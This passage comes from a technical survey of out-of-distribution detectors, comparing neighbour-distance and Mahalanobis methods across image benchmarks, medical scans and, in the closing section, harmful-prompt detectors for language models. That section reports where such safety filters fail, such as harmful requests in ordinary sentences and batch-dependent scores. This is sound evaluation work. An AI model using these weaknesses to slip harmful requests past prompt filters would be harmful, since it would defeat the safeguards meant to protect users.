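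| ID data and network | OOD data | FPR95, plain r_k | FPR95, D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | MNIST | 31.3% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Average of seven | 36.8% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | SVHN | 17.5% | 25.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Average of seven | 23.4% | 17.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Textures | 11.9% | 15.9% |
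| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Average of seven | 57.1% | 54.6% |

D-KNN detected 97.7% of the MNIST digits with 5% false alarms, so the total variation distance between the WideResNet's features for digits and for ID pictures was at least 0.927. The encoder had kept the difference between them, but plain r_k still missed about a third of the digits. However, giving equal weight to the two parts also made several results worse, and a user who doesn't know the OOD inputs cannot tell whether it will help or hurt.

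Peng and colleagues prove that D-KNN's errors vanish under ideal neural collapse. The theorem assumes that the average OOD score exceeds the average ID score by at least Δ, however tightly the ID scores cluster. With a threshold halfway between the averages, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the false alarm rate by 4σ²/Δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the ID scores. This bound is 4% when σ is a tenth of Δ, and it goes to zero as σ does.

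The proof does not bound how many OOD inputs the detector misses. If half of all OOD inputs score the same as the average ID input and the other half score 2Δ higher, the averages differ by Δ, but the detector misses half of the OOD inputs. The theorem also assumes that the encoder provides a gap, so it cannot show that a gap remains after collapse.

### Encoders that preserve distances

One could instead design the encoder so that it cannot place very different pictures close together. Suppose the distance between any two feature vectors is always between a and b times the distance between the pictures, for some positive constants a and b. If every OOD picture is more than g from every ID picture, then every OOD feature vector is more than ag from every ID feature vector. By Garov and Chaudhuri's argument, a nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold of ag would catch every OOD input.

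Residual layers, which output their input plus a correction, are one way to build such an encoder. If the correction changes by at most half as much as the input does, two inputs remain at least half as far apart after the layer as before it. After ten such layers, however, the inputs are guaranteed to keep just 1/1,024 of their original distance.

The lower bound also cannot hold for all possible pictures if the encoder reduces 3,072 colour values to 512 features, because no continuous map of that kind can keep every picture distinct. The bound might hold on a smaller set containing the ID pictures, but unfamiliar pictures could lie outside that set. Scaling the feature vectors to length one would then merge any that point in the same direction.

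Preserving distances can also raise the bound on false alarms, because covering the ID pictures may take many more cells when the encoder keeps all the differences between them. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity, since moving a striped pattern sideways can change nearly every pixel without changing what the picture shows. Ideally, the encoder would preserve only the differences that separate ID from OOD inputs, but the user does not know in advance which those are.

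### The "wrong questions" argument

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this problem has no simple fix. A distance-based detector tests whether an input's features are far from the training features, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. Training a classifier only on ID classes does not require it to learn features for which these two questions have the same answer.

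In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as the OOD inputs. The network classified 95% of ID pictures correctly. But its training had never required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 53.7%, close to chance. Dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely in a plot of the two main feature directions. The plot could hide differences in other directions, so it does not by itself prove that detection was impossible.

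To estimate the best possible performance, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features and tested it on new examples. This "oracle" uses information that no ordinary detector has, but it still could not fully separate ImageNet pictures from the hardest OOD collections. Even with the largest encoder they tested, a version of DINOv2, its AUROC was below 95% on one of these collections.

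Their oracle is linear, so they go too far in treating the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses the features. If ID features lie at −1 and 1 on a line and OOD features lie at 0, a linear score has an AUROC of 50%, while neighbour distance separates ID from OOD perfectly. The true limit is the total variation distance between the ID and OOD feature distributions, which a linear classifier can underestimate. With hundreds of features, a linear classifier may come close to this limit, but the experiment does not show how close.

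Another of their experiments is stronger evidence against using one distance for all OOD inputs. They computed Mahalanobis distance using only the feature directions that best separated ID pictures from a given OOD collection. AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one encoder, the directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on two others. A user without OOD examples could not have chosen the right directions for each collection.

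Adding OOD examples to the training data helped only with inputs similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unseen" class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the unseen class but often did not assign hamsters and mice to it.

These results rule out a general guarantee that classifier features will reveal OOD inputs, but they do not show that such features always fail. Sun and colleagues' contrastive encoder reached an average AUROC of 97.93% on CIFAR-10. The two questions also give the same ranking whenever the encoder and the OOD inputs meet the condition in the Neyman–Pearson argument for low-density rejection.

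*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues but is presented as complementary to their work. Balachandran found that a mistake in building a test can also create a large gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors. In a test on scanned documents, the supposedly OOD class, memos, had been part of the training data. A supervised classifier separated memos from the other documents perfectly, while neighbour distance had an AUROC of only 63.4%. When Balachandran retrained the encoders without memos, neighbour distance reached 92.4%.

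The gap remained when the tests were built correctly. Balachandran also measured how features respond when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 correctly built tests, a classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples of these responses had AUROCs between 87% and 100%. No detector fitted to ID data alone closed the gap.

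## Benchmarks that change the unfamiliar inputs

Sun and colleagues call their detector OOD-agnostic and training-agnostic. One can test the first claim by changing only the OOD images and keeping the encoder, detector and threshold fixed. The detection rate then varies greatly.

### One threshold, four collections

The table shows results for 10,000 hypothetical inputs, 1% of them OOD, calculated from the miss rates that Sun and colleagues measured with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with cross-entropy. The detector raises 495 false alarms in every row.

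| OOD inputs resemble | Missed (FPR95) | Flags that are right | OOD share of accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 10.90% | 15% | 0.12% |
| iNaturalist | 59.77% | 7.5% | 0.63% |
| SUN | 68.88% | 5.9% | 0.73% |
| Places | 78.15% | 4.2% | 0.82% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that caught every OOD input would be right in only 17% of its flags, so the result for Textures is close to the best possible. If the inputs resemble Places, about one flagged input in 24 is OOD. The detector also does little to protect the classifier in this case, because the OOD share of the inputs that reach the classifier falls only from 1% to 0.82%.

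Textures is easy for only some encoders. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, the detector missed 39.91% of Textures images but only 7.30% of iNaturalist images. The ranking of collections by difficulty therefore depends on both the encoder and the pictures.

### Different winners on different collections

Mahalanobis distance is based on a Gaussian for each class and gives more weight to deviations in directions where the class varies little. Sun and colleagues compared it with neighbour distance on one CIFAR-10 encoder, which was also trained with cross-entropy.

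| OOD collection | FPR95, neighbour distance | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 27.97% | 9.24% |
| iSUN | 24.68% | 6.02% |
| Textures | 26.74% | 23.21% |
| LSUN | 18.50% | 67.73% |
| Places365 | 47.84% | 83.50% |
| Average | 29.15% | 37.94% |

Neighbour distance has the better average, but Mahalanobis distance does better on three of the five collections. The average weights the collections equally, and the ranking could change with the mix a user faces. For example, if all OOD inputs resembled either SVHN or LSUN, Mahalanobis distance would miss fewer overall whenever more than about 72% resembled SVHN. Subject matter does not reliably predict which method will do better either, since Mahalanobis distance missed 68% of the scenes in LSUN but only 6% of those in iSUN.

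An invented class with two features shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose its 1,000 training inputs follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.01 along the other. An OOD input near the centre but 0.05 off the long axis is five standard deviations out, so Mahalanobis distance easily detects it. With k = 50, its neighbour distance is about 0.08. An ordinary ID input 1.5 standard deviations along the long axis has a neighbour distance of about 0.19, so the neighbour detector ranks the OOD input as more familiar. Now suppose the class forms a ring instead. An OOD input at the ring's centre is also at the class centre, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, even though every training point is one radius away.

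Such reversals are unavoidable in theory. For any positive score s with a finite average over ID inputs, we can define an OOD density q proportional to s × p, where p is the ID density. The ratio q/p then ranks inputs exactly as s does, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other detector catches more of these OOD inputs at any given false alarm rate. Every such score is therefore optimal for at least one OOD distribution, though it performs poorly on some other. The results for SVHN and LSUN show that switching between sets of ordinary photographs can change which detector performs best, although the lemma doesn't guarantee that real images resemble the distributions constructed here.

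The results also depend on the encoder. With a contrastively trained encoder, Mahalanobis distance did better than neighbour distance only on SVHN, where it missed 1.51% of the images and neighbour distance missed 2.42%. With the same encoder, neighbour distance missed 1.78% of LSUN but 21.52% of LSUN-FIX, a differently prepared set of LSUN pictures, and 38.83% of CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10.

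### Can a few collections stand in for all OOD data?

Sun and colleagues write in a footnote that universal OOD data is hard to simulate, so they approximate it with "a diverse yet finite collection of datasets".

If each collection followed the uniform model in the proof, the detector would have the same miss rate on all of them, apart from sampling error. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) shows that with n OOD pictures and a fixed threshold, the standard error of FPR95 is at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point for 10,000 pictures. But the ImageNet results differ by up to 67 points.

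Four collections are too small a sample to show whether they approximate universal OOD data on average, though they might do so even if none does alone. Their miss rates have a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the standard error of their average would be about 15 points even if they had been drawn at random from all the collections a user might meet. Adding more pictures to each collection would not reduce this. The four were not drawn at random, either. SUN and Places both contain scenes, so scenes make up half of the average, and leaving out Textures raises it from 54% to 69%. A benchmark can measure the miss rate on Places to within a point or so, but it can't give the miss rate on an untested collection.

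Some of the recorded misses are also faults in the benchmark. A picture from an OOD collection may contain an object from an ID class, and the detector is then right to accept it. *In or Out?* took 400 pictures from each of eleven collections and removed every one that contained an ImageNet object. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that 288 pictures remained for Textures and 153 for Places. Sun and colleagues took their Places pictures from the same benchmark, so ID objects in those pictures could explain much of the 78% miss rate.

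Familiar objects in the test pictures cannot explain the whole difference between Places and Textures. If the samples of 400 are representative, 62% of Places pictures contain an ImageNet object. Even if the detector accepted all of those, it must have missed at least 43% of the rest. By the same reasoning, it missed at most 15% of the Textures pictures without ImageNet objects. The scanned memos that Balachandran found among the training data were a more extreme case of the same fault, because the whole OOD class was familiar.

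### Near and far collections

OpenOOD, a benchmark that many recent papers use, divides OOD datasets into a near-OOD group, which resembles the ID data, and a far-OOD group, which does not. For CIFAR-10, the near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group is MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. For ImageNet, the near group is SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far group is iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

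The table gives FPR95 for each group. The first three rows come from Yang and colleagues' experiments for their OODD detector, and the last three come from *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026). ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Mahalanobis++ scales feature vectors to length one before fitting the Gaussians, as the neighbour detector does before measuring distances.

| ID data and network | Neighbour distance, near / far | Mahalanobis, near / far | Mahalanobis++, near / far |
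|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 34% / 24% | 50% / 32% | not tested |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 61% / 54% | 84% / 72% | not tested |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 60% / 27% | 79% / 62% | not tested |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74% / 34% | 85% / 63% | 69% / 20% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 71% / 32% | 66% / 30% | 66% / 25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 72% / 35% | 69% / 30% | 68% / 25% |

Neighbour distance outperforms plain Mahalanobis distance on all four ResNets but does worse on both transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Mahalanobis++ outperforms neighbour distance on all three ImageNet networks. Some of neighbour distance's original advantage over Mahalanobis distance therefore seems to have come from scaling the features, not from avoiding the Gaussian assumption.

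According to *COMBOOD* (2026), neighbour distance was the best method for both near and far OOD in OpenOOD's own evaluation, among methods that leave the trained network unchanged. The paper presents a hybrid detector that improves on neighbour distance in most tests. Some of the OpenOOD scores were already close. For CIFAR-100, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) lists OpenOOD results on near OOD with an AUROC of 80.2% for neighbour distance and 80.9% for an energy score computed from the classifier's outputs.

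On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, Shin and Kim report that neighbour distance detects near-OOD inputs less well than the classifier's highest class probability, with an AUROC of 68.6% against 76.0%. On far-OOD inputs, neighbour distance does better, with 90.3% against 85.2%.

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a fox. If the cat and dog features are 0.4 apart and the distance threshold is 0.3, a fox halfway between them is only 0.2 from either group and may well be accepted as familiar, but the classifier will probably be unsure whether it is a cat or a dog. For an input far from both groups, the classifier can be confidently wrong, but the neighbour distance is large. Their detector, NNGuide, therefore multiplies the classifier's confidence by a measure of similarity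 to the nearest training features. It lowered average FPR95 over five ImageNet collections from 42.73% to 27.81% on a ResNet-50 and from 54.45% to 34.20% on a vision transformer.

Shin and Kim combine scores differently, by adding to a detector's score a measure of how unusual the input is along 16 directions in feature space that are typical of the predicted class. This raised near-OOD AUROC for all 18 detectors they tried on all seven networks. For neighbour distance on the ResNet-50, AUROC rose to 75.3%, still below that of the highest class probability on its own.

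Whether a collection counts as "near" or "far" depends on the classification used and the dataset it is compared with. Park and colleagues cite a classification that puts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the near group for ImageNet, whereas OpenOOD puts both in the far group. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured distances with CLIP, a model trained on images and text, and found that SVHN is at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from Tiny ImageNet.

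### Large pretrained encoders

Encoders trained on far more data than ImageNet make many OOD collections easy to detect. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight networks. With EVA02-L, a network pretrained on a larger set of images, the best detector missed 1.2% of a collection of plants and 16.9% of NINCO. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone, the best detector missed 31.4% of the plants and 59.4% of NINCO.

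Their own collection, Fi-ImageNet-1k, is much harder. It contains 655 pictures from the ImageNet validation set that, on close inspection, belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet's annotators had labelled an electric ray. Because these pictures come from the same source as the ID data, a detector cannot rely on differences in style or image processing.

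Neighbour distance missed between 75.3% and 91.5% of the 655 unfamiliar pictures, depending on the network. The lowest miss rate for any detector was 64.4%, from a relative of Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3, a network with 6.7 billion parameters. Neighbour distance missed 84.0% on that same network, so even a very large encoder did not solve the problem. The standard error with 655 pictures is below two percentage points, far too small to explain these miss rates.

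For every network in the comparison, Fi-ImageNet-1k was harder than all 14 earlier collections, judged by the best detector on each. Rozumnyi and colleagues had looked for pictures that people had already mistaken for ID classes, so the 15 collections are not exchangeable, and results on the earlier 14 were a poor guide to this one. If the collections were exchangeable, the newest would have a one in 15 chance of being the hardest. A deployed classifier may also receive inputs through a process that selects for confusing cases.

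With EVA02-L, seven detectors each had the lowest FPR95 on at least one of the 15 collections. NNGuide came first on Places, and plain neighbour distance did not come first on any. A user without OOD data therefore has to choose a detector without knowing which one will suit future inputs.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose detectors from the geometry of the ID features. Their method measures how far the classes have collapsed and predicts a shortlist of detectors. They trained it on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed choice did, cutting the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. But this comparison counts only the best detector on the shortlist, and a user would still have to pick from about eight. On 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

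### Medical images

Results in medicine are mixed. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used microscope slides of two common lung cancers as ID data. The researchers took features from large pretrained pathology models, trained a small classifier on them, and applied 40 existing detectors. On five collections of other cancers, neighbour distance had AUROCs between 78% and 81% when the features described whole slides, compared with 91% to 95% for Mahalanobis distance.

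Neighbour distance did worse when the features came from small patches of each slide, with AUROCs between 49% and 73% on the same collections. On slides with a different chemical stain, which a person could easily tell apart, its AUROC was 43.4%, worse than chance, compared with 85.9% using whole-slide features. The pretrained patch features still contained the information needed to detect these slides, because Kahya and colleagues' own detector, which compares those features with text descriptions and one example slide per ID class, reached 99.7%. The small classifier only had to tell two lung cancers apart, so it may have discarded the difference in stain, much as collapsed features discard what a classifier doesn't need.

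Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the opposite ranking with networks that outline the liver in MRI and CT scans. Neighbour distance was much better than Mahalanobis distance on both raw and averaged features. Mahalanobis distance also worked well after they reduced the number of dimensions.

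They defined OOD differently, however, counting a scan as OOD if the network outlined the liver badly, which usually meant a score below 95% on a standard measure of overlap with the correct outline. A scan from the usual source can therefore be OOD, and one from a new hospital can be ID. This definition is arguably closer to what a clinician needs to know, but none of the guarantees about inputs from another distribution covers it.

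### Prompts to language models

Neighbour methods also apply to text once an encoder has turned each prompt into a vector. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) treat safe prompts as ID and harmful ones as OOD. Their detector, T3, stores about 40,000 safe prompts. It checks whether a new prompt falls inside the neighbourhoods of stored ones and takes three related measurements. T3 fits a model to these measurements for safe prompts, without using any harmful examples.

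The results again depend on the collection. One version of T3 had an AUROC of 99.4% on OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, and 95.8% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Its AUROC was 60.8% on BeaverTails and 58.0% on XSTest, two other collections of unsafe prompts. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts, it would flag 2.0% of safe prompts for OffensEval and 87.6% for XSTest.

Harmful requests can be written in ordinary sentences, as many in XSTest are. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts must deviate from natural language to work, but that may be true only of elaborate attacks. The very high score on OffensEval may partly reflect format, because the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant and the offensive ones are tweets. Two of T3's measurements also depend on distances between test prompts, so its score for one prompt can change with the rest of the batch. Results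 on a batch with many similar harmful prompts might therefore not predict performance when such prompts arrive one at a time.

They also adapted NNGuide to text. Its AUROC ranged from 84.3% on prompts that violate policies about code down to 16.2% on MaliciousInstruct, a set of malicious instructions. NNGuide differs from plain neighbour distance, so this is only indirect evidence about r_k. But an AUROC of 16.2% means the detector usually ranked a malicious instruction as more familiar than a safe prompt, so no threshold would make it useful.
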